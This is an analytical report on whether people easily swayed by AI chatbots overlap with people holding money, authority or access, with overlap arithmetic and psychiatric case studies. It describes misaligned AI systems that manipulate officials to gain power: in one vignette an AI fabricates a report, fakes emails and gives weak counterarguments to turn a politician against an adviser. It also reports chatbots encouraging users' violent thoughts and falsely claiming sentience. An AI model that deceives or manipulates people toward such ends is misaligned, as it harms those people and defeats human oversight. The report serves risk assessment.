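# Do highly susceptible people and people with leverage overlap enough to matter?

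## What is the argument that susceptible people rarely hold power?

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots. A chatbot can lead a few of them into drastic action. A few could do great harm with one decision, because they run a company, command soldiers or administer a power grid's computers. The danger from a manipulative AI system depends partly on how many people are in both groups, and common sense suggests that hardly any are.

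The question arises from a concern about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that a capable agent with bad objectives would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over humans to achieve them. Such a system could try technical routes, such as an exploit that gets it off its developer's servers. If the software is secure, the system may still be able to persuade people to help. An employee could hand over a password that no program could guess, and a rich admirer could rent computers the system can't afford. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the general point that a system that cannot yet act in the world by itself might get humans to act for it.

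A developer's safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that deploying a system in a given setting keeps risk acceptably low. The simplest argument it can include is an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake et al., 2025) held that safety cases for systems at the time could still rest on inability, but that manipulation should be treated as a separate threat.

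It has become harder to claim that AI systems cannot persuade people. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. AI systems were better than expert humans at changing people's views on policy and at getting them to give to charity. The margin over champion debaters and professional canvassers was about five points, by Tadepalli's account. A five-point advantage on a policy question is far from evidence that a system could talk someone into sabotage, and both Tadepalli and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubt that the results hold outside the lab. Still, a developer might retreat to the narrower claim that the system can sway some people, but hardly any of those who could do serious damage. That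 is also an inability argument, but it depends on facts about the users.

### Susceptibility and leverage

From here on, susceptibility means how likely a person is to take a consequential action that they would not have taken without an AI system's urging. A change of opinion counts only if an action follows. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The definition here includes both because, although the distinction matters ethically, a treasurer who wires the money does the same damage in either case.

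Leverage is how much harm or change one person's action can cause. It comes in several kinds:

- Money buys computing power, labour and lobbying.
- Authority lets a person give orders or sign things into force.
- Access opens a server room, a laboratory or a database, often to someone on a modest salary.
- Expertise allows a person to do what others could not, as with a virologist or a chip designer.
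- Audience lets one person's belief become the belief of many.

The people who have access are often not the people who have an audience. A systems administrator may have enormous access and no audience, while a podcaster who has never had a background check may have an enormous audience and no access.

The overlap is the set of users who are above a stated threshold on both susceptibility and leverage. A useful way to express its size is relative prevalence, R: the share of people with leverage who are susceptible, divided by the share of all users who are. If R is 1, the two traits are independent, and knowing that someone is a senator tells you nothing about how easily a chatbot could lead them. The small-overlap argument needs R to be well below 1. (R is one factor among several in a risk estimate, so a low R does not by itself make the risk low.)

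There is a complication, which is that "susceptible" covers at least three different things.

Chatbot-linked delusion, which the press often calls "AI psychosis", is a fixed false belief that formed or grew during heavy chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. *Manipulating minds*, a study by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for the think tank RAND, examines it as a possible national security problem. The leading hypothesis it describes is that the chatbot's sycophancy (its tendency to agree with and flatter the user) and the user's cognitive vulnerabilities reinforce each other over sustained use. If that is right, a delusion takes many hours of chatbot use and usually some prior vulnerability, and there are decent reasons to expect people with demanding jobs to have less spare time and fewer such vulnerabilities.

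Being deceived for gain is closer to ordinary fraud, in which someone tells whatever story will get them the money, password or file they want. Here wealth and rank may make a person harder to fool on any one attempt while attracting many more attempts. For example, a cautious millionaire could face a hundred attempts in the time a careless pensioner faces two.

Deference means accepting an AI system's advice without adequate checking because it has usually been useful. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, lists fraud among the obvious dangers but treats deference as more insidious, since people who use models as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners may come to trust them and follow their advice. A person can become deferential without being ill, lonely or greedy, simply by rightly trusting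 a good adviser for a long time. Deference also saves the most effort for people with the most decisions to make.

So R could easily be far below 1 for delusion, near 1 for fraud and above 1 for deference. These are guesses about direction, but they give reason to doubt any single figure for the overlap.

### The argument for a small overlap

At its strongest the argument has three steps, and it does not require any of them to hold without exception.

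The traits and circumstances that make people easy to manipulate also tend to keep them away from money and office. Someone who is isolated, desperate, in a psychotic episode or prone to acting on whatever they heard last will find it hard to keep a job for twenty years, let alone build a company or win an election. The documented delusion cases partly fit this argument. *Manipulating Minds* reports that most of the affected people had prior mental health conditions or delusions, and that the most plausible cases of unplanned harm are "not concentrated" among people able to affect national security.

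That is about as close as the published literature comes to the small-overlap claim, and it is weaker than it looks. The RAND researchers themselves describe the case evidence as sparse and uneven. "Not concentrated" among the powerful would also be true if R were exactly 1. The finding usefully rules out the possibility that officials are especially prone to delusion, but the small-overlap argument depends on their being especially resistant to it.

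The next step in the argument is vetting, the screening of people before or while they hold a sensitive position. Governments check debts, drug use and foreign contacts before granting a security clearance, and banks check the people who will move their money. Screening also happens informally, since a candidate for chief executive has usually spent decades among colleagues who would have noticed wild beliefs or bad judgment. This step is plausible, but so far it rests on reasoning alone. Vetting also covers some kinds of leverage much better than others, because founders, heirs and elected politicians go through little formal screening. It is also unclear how a vetting officer would detect deference, since a check for debts would not reveal that a candidate lets a chatbot draft every memo.

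The last step concerns the people whom selection and vetting miss. They are busy, and a minister with twelve meetings a day has no time for the all-night sessions in which delusions seem to grow. They also work amid checks, which are procedures or colleagues that can stop a person's action before it does harm, such as a second signature on a payment. The pass-through probability, c, is the chance that a manipulated person's action gets past these checks, and there is reason to hope that it is low in large organizations. A general's order has to travel through officers who can question it, and a company will probably put a finance director on leave within a week if they start talking about messages from a conscious machine.

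Together, these points make a good argument. Even if each of the three filters misses some susceptible people, very few can get past all three, provided that the filters don't all miss the same people.

Deference is the reason to worry about that proviso. A solvent, sane and well-liked official could do well in selection, pass vetting, and still rely on an AI adviser because it has been right all year. She would not have time to check the advice, and the colleagues who might object may be asking the same assistant.

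The argument also works best when AI systems meet susceptible people by chance, whereas a recruiter chooses whom to approach. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, Vinci, a former CIA officer, recalls that Soviet espionage in the Cold War focused on recruiting powerful individuals, which suggests that some of them could be recruited. The RAND researchers are likewise most concerned about harm that a hostile state or a severely misaligned system aims at particular individuals or groups. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of behaviours to test models for, includes a category for the manipulation of leaders, and one of its warning signs is a model that changes its persuasion strategy according to the user's apparent authority. A low R means that such a system must search longer, though perhaps not much longer if users describe their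 jobs in the chat.

### The case that powerful people are easy targets

Two forum posts push the other way, and they do so for quite different reasons.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a debate with a friend who held that there is mostly "an efficient market for power". The friend argued that a society, unlike a computer, doesn't go from working normally to being controlled by an intruder within a minute, because people notice strange events, adapt and push back. The post counters that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over states, so a very capable AI could pick a human proxy and help that person do the same, or try many proxies and back the ones who make progress. An unstable period helps, but the AI could wait for one or cause one.

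The post's author also suspects that the heads of the largest AI companies will be "vastly more susceptible" than most people, because the job selects for those who expect AI to turn out well and people are biased towards things they helped to make. The author adds that Sam Altman of OpenAI has publicly expressed interest in delegating to an AI chief executive. Someone who controlled such a company would have extraordinary leverage, since its models write code that runs nearly everywhere and its chat products reach almost a billion people.

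Individuals have seized states before, though most people with such ambitions failed, as the post concedes. The claim about leverage comes with a mechanism and seems broadly right. The post gives two sensible reasons for its claim about susceptibility, selection and pride of authorship. But these reasons only suggest that the executives are more inclined to think well of the system, and the post needs to show that they are more likely to take a drastic step because the system urged it. One could equally argue that these executives are less susceptible, because they hear about their models' failures before anybody else. The post also gives no evidence for the word "vastly".

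The post half agrees with the small-overlap argument as it applies to the general population. It grants that the people whom current AIs can sway are probably "more mentally ill than average", but supposes that smarter models will sway everyone else too. Much of its argument depends on that supposition, which gets only one sentence. In support of the small-overlap argument, a commenter says that security experts and engineers, the helpers a power-seeking system would most want, seem surprisingly resistant to emotional attachment to chatbots. This is one person's impression of what people post online, so it is weak evidence, as is most of the evidence on either side of that exchange.

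Cody Rushing's *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, from early 2026, is the more serious challenge, because its argument applies even if powerful people are not gullible. Rushing asks the reader to imagine being a busy politician whose AI reports that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences. The AI has fabricated a think tank report that makes his advice look poor. Angry emails arrive, some of them fake. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments. The last time the politician overruled this AI, on an infrastructure bill, the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

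Rushing argues that AI persuasion should be pictured as advice from a trusted adviser, not a salesman's pitch. A politician with a superb AI adviser has strong incentives to believe it, because it has a good track record, colleagues trust it too, and anyone who verifies everything will lose ground to rivals who don't. The AI doesn't need to make people believe absurd claims, only false ones that sound reasonable to someone with no special reason to doubt them.

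Some of this argument has support. Rushing cites US defense secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that the Grok model would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. There is also a real example of deference near power. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* recounts how a false, AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear components almost led the US military to board it. An analyst's query to a chatbot was enough to bring the military that close, even though nobody had set out to deceive anyone.

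Rushing gives no data for two other premises, that most government officials will not make the effort to verify and that those who distrust their AIs will be outcompeted. The post cites tobacco executives who maintained for years that smoking was safe as evidence that the truth does not reliably win out. But their public statements are poor evidence of what they believed, and in any case they had a lot of money at stake. Rushing is open about the larger assumptions: AIs that outperform humans at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold, models that may collude with one another, training that fails to correct them, and no mitigations in place.

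The best objection comes from a commenter on Rushing's post, who observes that human technical advisers are often biased too and that politicians often trust them too much or too little, yet this "has not been deadly to democracies". Rushing replies that no human adviser ever reached so many decision makers at once or summarized so much of what they read, and that until now politicians still did most of the thinking about whom to believe. The commenter agrees that the temptation to defer to systems this strong on every strategic question would be large, but maintains that "persuasion" is the wrong name for it.

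The critic is probably right about the name, and the difference between delusion and deference matters for the overlap. A lack of time can protect powerful people from delusion, as the small-overlap argument holds, because they cannot spend their nights talking to a chatbot. It can also lead them to defer to the chatbot, as in Rushing's vignette, because they cannot check what it tells them. Rushing expects a sufficiently capable AI to sway most people, including officials, and does not claim that officials are easier to sway than others. That would put R close to 1, and almost everyone with leverage would then be in the overlap.

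## How does the overlap enter a risk estimate?

R is a ratio, so the danger can be small even when R is near 1, if hardly anyone with leverage uses the system or the system can sway hardly anyone. Converting R to a number of people requires multiplying it by other quantities, and estimating harm from that number requires further multiplication.

### From two shares to a number of people

Suppose a system has N users, that a share p of them is susceptible and that a share q has leverage. The number of people with leverage is then N × q. By the definition of R, the share of those people who are susceptible is R × p, so:

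expected overlap = N × p × q × R

If one in 1,000 users has leverage, a town of 100,000 users has 100 people with leverage. If one in 100 users is susceptible and R = 1, we should expect one of those 100 people to be susceptible. If R = 0.1, we should expect one such person across ten such towns.

R also equals the share of susceptible people who have leverage, divided by the share of all users who have leverage. A researcher could therefore estimate R by looking for cases among officials or for officials among cases.

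Without R, the two shares tell us almost nothing about the overlap. It's tempting to think that two rare traits must almost never coincide, but that follows only if they are independent. What p and q do settle is a pair of limits known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ overlapping share ≤ min(p, q)

The upper limit holds because the overlap can't be bigger than the smaller group. The lower limit is above zero only when the two shares add up to more than 1. If seven people in a room of ten wear glasses and five have beards, at least two must have both. When p and q are both tiny, the overlap can be anything from nobody to the whole smaller group.

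The lower limit on the overlap can be zero even when susceptibility is common. If 90% of users were susceptible and one in 100,000 had leverage, the overlap could still be empty, because everyone with leverage could be among the resistant 10%. That is logically possible but very hard to believe.

### A worked example with ChatGPT's numbers

ChatGPT is used as the example because it is so widely used. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) gives "more than 1.2 billion" in December. The estimate therefore uses N = 1.2 billion weekly users.

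There is no good figure for p, because nobody has counted the people who would take a drastic step at a chatbot's urging. The example uses the closest available figure as a stand-in. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The value of q, one user in 100,000, is an assumption not based on a survey. It sets the threshold for leverage high enough that only 12,000 of ChatGPT's users meet it.

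With these values, ChatGPT has 840,000 susceptible users and 12,000 with leverage. If R = 1, the expected number of people in both groups is 8.4. The Fréchet bounds allow anything from 0 to 12,000.

The actual overlap in any week would vary around the expected overlap. If people become susceptible independently of one another, the number of people in the overlap closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. The chance that the overlap includes at least one person is then 1 − e^(−expected overlap). At R = 1 that chance is over 99.9%. At R = 0.1 the expected overlap falls to 0.84 people, but the chance is still about 57%. At R = 0.01 it is about 8%. It would fall to 1% only if R were about 0.0012, meaning that people with leverage were over 800 times less likely to be susceptible than everybody else.

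Which of these numbers matters depends on the danger. For accidental harm, the relevant figure is the expected number of people in the overlap. If a system is looking for a helper, the chance that there is at least one such person matters more, because one may be enough.

OpenAI's 0.07% is a poor measure of susceptibility. It counts signs of illness, whatever their cause, and someone in a manic episode may ignore the chatbot's suggestions. It also leaves out deference. OpenAI warns that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare cases. If that system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about five sevenths of the 0.07% would be false alarms, and the expected overlap at R = 1 would drop from 8.4 to 2.4. The 0.07% could also be too low, because a person can be deluded without showing it in a chat.

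The 0.07% estimate is also a year older than the user count. A New York Times report in The Telegraph India applied it to the 800 million users at the time and got 560,000 people, although the report gave the rate as monthly, while OpenAI's own page gives it as weekly. The 840,000 figure assumes that the rate stayed the same while the user base grew by half and OpenAI replaced its models.

A different stand-in gives a different answer. OpenAI estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is arguably closer to what a manipulator would look for. That would be 1.8 million people, and 18 in the overlap at R = 1. (Some users show signs of both, so one shouldn't add the two figures together.)

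The choice of q changes the result even more. If the threshold for leverage is lowered so that one user in 1,000 meets it, 1.2 million people qualify and the expected overlap is 840. If it is raised so that only one in ten million meets it, 120 people qualify and the expected overlap is 0.084. Both figures are equally correct because they concern different amounts of harm, so a claim that "the overlap is tiny" means little without a stated threshold for leverage.

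The estimate also assumes that people become susceptible independently of one another, which may be wrong. Chatbot users all talk to roughly the same model, and its developer can change it for all of them at once. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated tests scored one version of GPT-5 at 27% compliant with the behaviour the company wanted, and the next version at 92%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, so the scores don't show how often things go wrong in ordinary use. But a change that large in the wrong direction would reach powerful people and everyone else in the same week. Suppose the model is harmless half the time and twice as bad as average the other half. The expected overlap at R = 1 would still be 8.4 people, but the chance of at least one such person would be 50% rather than over 99.9%, and during the bad half there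 would be about 17 at once.

### How far the answer depends on the link between the traits

R can look like a modest correction to the sum. In fact it can easily swamp everything else, as a standard statistical model shows.

In this model, a bivariate normal, each person has a hidden score for susceptibility and another for leverage. Both scores follow a bell curve, and a single number, the correlation, describes how strongly they are related. A person counts as susceptible if their susceptibility score is at least about 3.19 standard deviations above average (the top 0.07%), and as having leverage if their leverage score is at least about 4.26 standard deviations above average (the top one in 100,000).

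| Correlation between the scores | Expected overlap | Implied R | Chance of at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 17% |
| −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 78% |
| 0 | 8.4 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| +0.1 | 35 | 4.1 | over 99.9% |
| +0.2 | 114 | 14 | over 99.9% |

These correlations are small, but moving from −0.2 to +0.2 multiplies the overlap by more than 600. At −0.1, leverage accounts for only 1% of the variation in susceptibility, and nobody would notice the pattern among their acquaintances.

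This is because people with leverage are so far out on their own curve, averaging about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of −0.1, their average susceptibility is therefore about 0.45 standard deviations below that of the general population. That shift is small for a typical person, but it cuts the share above the susceptibility threshold from 0.07% to about 0.013%, because a bell curve thins out quickly in its tail.

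A small difference in average susceptibility between powerful people and everyone else can greatly change how many powerful people are highly susceptible. The argument for a small overlap therefore only requires powerful people to be slightly less susceptible on average. But the overlap would be several times larger than chance if the habits that bring people power, such as acting fast on incomplete information, also made them slightly easier to influence.

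All this assumes that the bell-curve model is right in the far tail, where there is almost no data. Even if a study of ordinary users established that the correlation between status and suggestibility is −0.1, we would still know almost nothing about whether the pattern continues among heads of government. Studying powerful people directly is not much easier. If a researcher examined 1,000 people with leverage, the expected number of cases at R = 1 would be only 0.7, so the chance of finding none would be about 50%. At R = 0.1 that chance would be about 93%. Finding no cases would therefore barely favour R = 0.1 over R = 1.

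The model may also be wrong to treat susceptibility as a stable trait, like height, that a long career would reveal. Some susceptibility comes in episodes. Experts in The Telegraph India list lack of sleep, depression and exposure to stimulants among the factors that can combine to tip people into psychosis, and all of these can affect people with power. The chair of a bank can lose a child and stop sleeping, and the twenty calm years that got her the job wouldn't have revealed how she would respond.

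The effect of episodes on R is easy to work out. Let f be the share of all susceptibility that comes from episodes striking people regardless of rank, and let R′ be the relative prevalence for the rest. Then:

R = f + (1 − f) × R′

So R can't fall below f. If every case came from such episodes, R would be 1. If 30% did, and the other 70% never occurred in anyone with leverage, R would be 0.3 and the expected overlap in the ChatGPT example would be about 2.5 people. With a correlation of −0.2, the bell-curve model gives 0.18 people. The two estimates differ more than tenfold only because the first model assumes that some susceptibility is unrelated to rank. Choosing between the models would take evidence about who develops delusions.

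Episodes also change how many people enter the overlap over time. With a stable trait, the same 8.4 people are in the overlap this week and next year. But if each episode lasts four weeks, and nobody has more than one in a year, 13 different sets of people pass through the overlap in twelve months, or about 109 people. A weekly figure can therefore badly understate how many people with leverage will be susceptible at some point. As a rough check, up to 3% of people develop a diagnosable psychotic disorder during their lives, according to the same report. Setting p at 3% would give an overlap of 360 at R = 1. These are people who will be ill at some time, with or without a chatbot, and most of them will not be in office when it happens.

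### Why a few people can dominate the estimate

Counting the people above the threshold gives a systems administrator at a regional bank the same weight as a head of government, and gives no weight to someone just below it.

A graded version drops the thresholds. Let s be the chance that a person acts as the system urges, and l the harm that follows if they do. The expected harm from one person is s × l. Adding this up over all the users gives:

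expected harm = N × (E[s] × E[l] + Cov(s, l))

Here E means the average over all users. Cov(s, l) is the covariance, which is positive if the people who could do more harm tend to be easier to move, negative if they tend to be harder to move, and zero if there is no such tendency. It does the job that R does in the headcount. (If s and l can each only be 0 or 1, the covariance is p × q × (R − 1), and the whole expression shrinks back to N × p × q × R.)

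The covariance matters so much because one person can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 999 could each do one unit of harm and one could do 10,000. If everyone has a 1% chance of acting as urged, the expected harm is about 110 units, of which 100 come from that one person.

If she were ten times harder to move, with a chance of 0.1%, the total would fall to 20. If she were ten times easier to move, it would rise to 1,010, with 899 of those units coming from the covariance. In both cases, the average susceptibility of the thousand users would barely change, staying within a hundredth of a percentage point of 1%. Doubling everybody else's susceptibility, which any survey would pick up, would add only 10 units to the original 110.

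Real leverage is probably even more lopsided than this. Most people's worst single decision would hurt a family or a small firm, while a handful of people could start a war. When l varies that much, even a precise average over ordinary users mostly measures people who contribute little to the total. The estimate requires s for the few people with very large l, and researchers know least about this group.

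This lopsidedness also makes the expected value a poor guide to a typical week. Suppose the 12 most powerful of the 12,000 account for half of all the harm that the group could do. At R = 1, the chance that any of those 12 is susceptible in a given week is about 0.8%. That half of the danger is therefore absent in almost every week, but in a rare week one person poses a large part of it. If episodes last four weeks, the chance of such a week at some point in a year is about 10%. A company watching for trouble could see none for years and wrongly conclude that the risk was low.

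### What colleagues' checks do to the number

Nobody in the overlap does any damage until an action goes through. Multiplying the overlap by the pass-through probability, c, allows for that:

N × p × q × R × c

If one action in ten gets through, the estimate in the example falls from 8.4 people to 0.84. Cutting R to 0.1 has the same effect, and applying both reductions gives 0.084. The formula assumes that every susceptible person acts when urged. A fuller estimate would also multiply by the chance that the system tries at all.

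The value of c has to describe the people in the overlap. An auditor might find that a firm's controls stop 99 out of 100 improper payments, but if most of those payments came from ordinary staff, that rate may not apply to a founder who controls the board and may face no real check. If susceptible people with leverage tend to work where nobody questions them, perhaps because that is how they lasted in the job, then their c is much higher than the average. An analyst who has already lowered l because "the committee would never allow it" would count the same check twice by also multiplying by c.

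Suppose that each of the 12,000 people needs a countersignature before acting, that any of five colleagues can provide it, and that only a susceptible colleague would sign something harmful. The chance that at least one of the five is susceptible is 1 − (1 − 0.0007)^5, or about 0.35%. Multiplying this by the expected 8.4 susceptible people with leverage gives 0.03 who also have a susceptible countersigner, so in a given week there is about a 3% chance that any such person exists. This rule, which most offices already have for large payments, reduces the expected number by more than a hundredfold drop in R would.

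The rule works less well when there are more colleagues to ask, because a determined person can keep asking until somebody agrees. With 50 possible signers instead of five, the expected number is about 0.29.

The weakest assumption is that a clear-headed colleague always refuses, since people countersign things without reading them. If each of five colleagues would approve 5% of harmful requests out of haste or politeness, the chance that at least one signs is about 23%, and the expected number rises from 0.03 to about 1.9. At that rate, carelessness matters far more than shared susceptibility.

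The calculation also depends on the colleagues' susceptibility being independent of the first person's. Independence seems a fair assumption for delusion, since there's no obvious reason for a treasurer and her deputy to have psychotic episodes in the same week.

It can fail badly for deference. Suppose a treasurer's AI assistant falsely tells her that a supplier has changed its bank account, and she asks a colleague to countersign the transfer. He is careful, so he checks with his own assistant, which runs on the same model and has read the same emails. It confirms the story. All five possible signers could do this in good faith, and the firm would record that two people had reviewed the payment.

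This could happen in an ordinary workplace. Mediasat describes OpenAI's "dots" as always-on agents that monitor a user's email and calendar and point out changes without being asked. They are on by default in the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organizations. Staff at those organizations would presumably get much of their advice from the same few models.

The Fréchet bounds apply to colleagues as well. If we know only that each of two people has a 0.07% chance of being susceptible, the chance that the second is susceptible when the first is could be anything from 0 to 100%. If their susceptibilities are independent, it is 0.07%. If the adviser has an even chance of convincing each colleague whenever it has convinced the treasurer, the chance that at least one of the five signs is about 97%, and the expected number is 8.1, compared with 0.03 under independence. If the adviser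 convinces all of them whenever it convinces her, c is 1 and the second signature adds no protection. The expected number is then 8.4, nearly 300 times the figure under independence.

Even 8.4 is probably too low for deference, because it is based on a rate of psychosis, which was not meant to measure deference. Suppose that 10% of people with leverage would act on a well-made false recommendation from an assistant they had come to trust. (The figure is invented, though Rushing would probably call it low.) That would be 1,200 of the 12,000. If each had five colleagues who erred independently at the same rate, about 490 of them would find a colleague to countersign. If the colleagues relied entirely on the same assistant, all 1,200 would. A countersigner who phoned the supplier on a number the assistant hadn't provided would restore most of the lost independence.

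## Who develops delusions while using chatbots?

No published study seems to have measured R for delusion by counting how many people in a large set of cases have leverage. Psychiatrists have started to count cases in hospital records, and a support group and several news organizations have gathered accounts from the people affected. But almost all the public information about those people's jobs comes from individual stories.

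### Hospital records

For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched for AI-related keywords in the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes by hand, which left 73 patients. They judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 of them. Another 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

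The 28 cases make up 0.013% of the patients searched. That is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users in one week. The researchers write that the two figures converge, but OpenAI's is about five times as large, and even a close match would mean little given the different populations and periods.

The published results cover age, sex, race, diagnosis and treatment history, but not employment, education or income, so age is the closest available measure of social position. The median age of the 28 cases was 27.5. Few people run a bank or command a regiment at that age, though a systems administrator could easily be that young. However, the 17 patients who had used chatbots harmlessly had a median age of 29, so the cases may be young mostly because psychiatric patients who use chatbots tend to be young.

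Seventeen of the 28 patients (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, so a background check beforehand would have found no earlier psychosis. But 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital. At least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients must therefore have had a history of medication (17 + 25 − 28). Unless many of those prescriptions date from the episode itself, most of these patients had already needed treatment for something. An employer might not have found out, though, or might not have cared about an old prescription for an antidepressant. The researchers put only three of the 28 in their category for previously healthy people in whom a chatbot set off new symptoms.

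Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes a similar search in the Central Denmark Region, led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. His team screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025, and found 38 whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. Only 11 of the 38 mainly involved delusions. Others involved suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders.

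The Danish team did not report employment or education either. It described the 38 affected patients by age, sex and type of symptom, and privacy rules prevented it from giving details of individual cases. The affected patients' median age was 28, compared with 27 for all the patients screened.

Both searches probably missed many people. Clinicians in the Danish service did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the team could find only patients who mentioned one and had it recorded in their notes. Aarhus University's *New research*, a press release about the study, reports that notes of harmful use became more common over time. The increase could reflect more harm, more chatbot use or psychiatrists taking more interest in chatbots.

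Knowing the patients' occupations would help only a little, because the two studies together contain just 39 cases of worsened psychosis or delusion. If one user in 1,000 has leverage and R = 1, we should expect about 0.04 people with leverage among the 39, so finding none would tell us almost nothing about R.

Researchers could learn more from records about ordinary responsibility, such as supervising other people at work. Suppose one user in ten is a supervisor. If R = 1, we would expect about four supervisors among 39 cases and about 40 among 400. Finding only 20 among the 400 would be good evidence that people with responsibility are less prone to these delusions, provided the records were a fair sample. Psychiatric notes often mention a patient's job, so a hospital could probably make this count without a new survey.

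### What people report about themselves

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe AI has harmed them psychologically, has the largest collection of cases. It had gathered 414 cases from 31 countries by May 2026, according to a BBC investigation cited in Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. The Guardian reported that over 60% of the group's members had no prior mental illness.

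That is far from the Vanderbilt figures, where 89% of the cases had a history of psychiatric medication. The RAND study falls in between. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports that RAND found 49 documented cases, about half of them in people with previous mental health conditions.

The disagreement matters because selection and vetting would have had few warning signs to detect if most of the people affected had no previous history of mental illness.

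Some of the gap probably comes from how each source learns about people's histories. Hospitals can check medical records, while a support group relies on what its members remember and choose to disclose. The expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) warns that media reports may lack medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia. But Vanderbilt's figure is also skewed, because every patient in that study was receiving mental health care. The study could not have included someone with no psychiatric history who recovered at home.

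Some of the reported cases in previously healthy people may be genuine. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) suggests that these people's vulnerability may have more to do with confirmation bias or openness to social influence than with the disordered thinking typical of schizophrenia. If so, plenty of successful people share the traits that made them vulnerable.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label the messages with 28 categories and checked a sample of the labels by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the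 chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

Some of these users wanted to act outside the chat. One came to believe that they had to kill OpenAI employees, and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another tried to found a church. The logs don't systematically record what means the users had. Moore and colleagues' survey included a few optional demographic questions, such as age and gender, and the logs from the Human Line Project came with no demographic information.

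Adding these collections together would also be a mistake. Some of the people in the BBC's investigation belong to the Human Line Project, which also supplied some of the chat logs. Journalists referred other participants to Moore and colleagues. A single articulate person could therefore appear in a newspaper, a support group's total and an academic paper, and be mistaken for three separate cases.

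### People with responsible jobs

Individual cases can't show how common delusions are among successful people, but they do show that a good career does not rule one out.

Futurism, a technology news site, interviewed a software architect it calls Daniel. He held a leadership role at a large financial services company, where he had worked for more than 20 years. He had stopped drinking in 2023 after struggling with alcoholism, and he and his relatives say he had no history of mania or psychosis. In January 2024 he bought smart glasses with Meta's AI built in, and was soon talking to it for hours every day. Over six months he came to believe that he had to usher in a "new dawn" for humanity, and he made dangerous trips into the Utah desert to wait for aliens. His delusions have since faded. At 52, he has lost his job and is deep in debt, and he says his children don't talk to him.

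Being busy did little to protect Daniel, because the glasses let him talk to the AI while he cooked or sat by the pool. He worked remotely, so his colleagues had little chance to notice anything wrong. At first nobody at home was likely to notice either, because his children had moved out and his wife was doing charity work abroad.

A Japanese neurologist, whom the BBC calls Taka, reportedly had no history of delusions or mental illness when he started using ChatGPT to discuss his work. According to Asia Business Daily, the chatbot called him a "revolutionary thinker", and he came to believe that he could read minds. He later became convinced that his backpack contained a bomb. He says that when he reached Tokyo Station, ChatGPT told him to get rid of it in a restroom, so he left it there. He also followed its advice to tell the police, who found nothing in the bag. He stopped using ChatGPT,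 but his delusions grew worse and he attacked his wife. The police arrested him, and he spent two months in hospital.

The neurologist's case comes closest to this report's definition of susceptibility, because he says he took specific actions on the chatbot's instructions. It also began with the kind of professional use that employers encourage.

The Guardian reported on an IT consultant in Amsterdam who spent €100,000 while deluded. Spending that much would ruin most households but would not buy much influence over other people.

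Clinicians provide a better-documented case. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer who had consistently done well in her studies and career and had no psychiatric history. She was caring for a small child who was often ill, and was under pressure to return to a demanding job. She began asking a chatbot for advice about her marriage, and within several months was using it for hours a day, often late at night. She came to believe that her husband was secretly writing its replies. Her symptoms receded over several weeks of treatment, which included medication, sleep and less chatbot use. Treuer and Incze do not claim that the chatbot caused the psychosis, and they note that people who are already becoming ill may seek out AI companionship.

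López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, describes another patient, a young woman who had worked on large language models and hoped a chatbot could digitally resurrect her dead brother.

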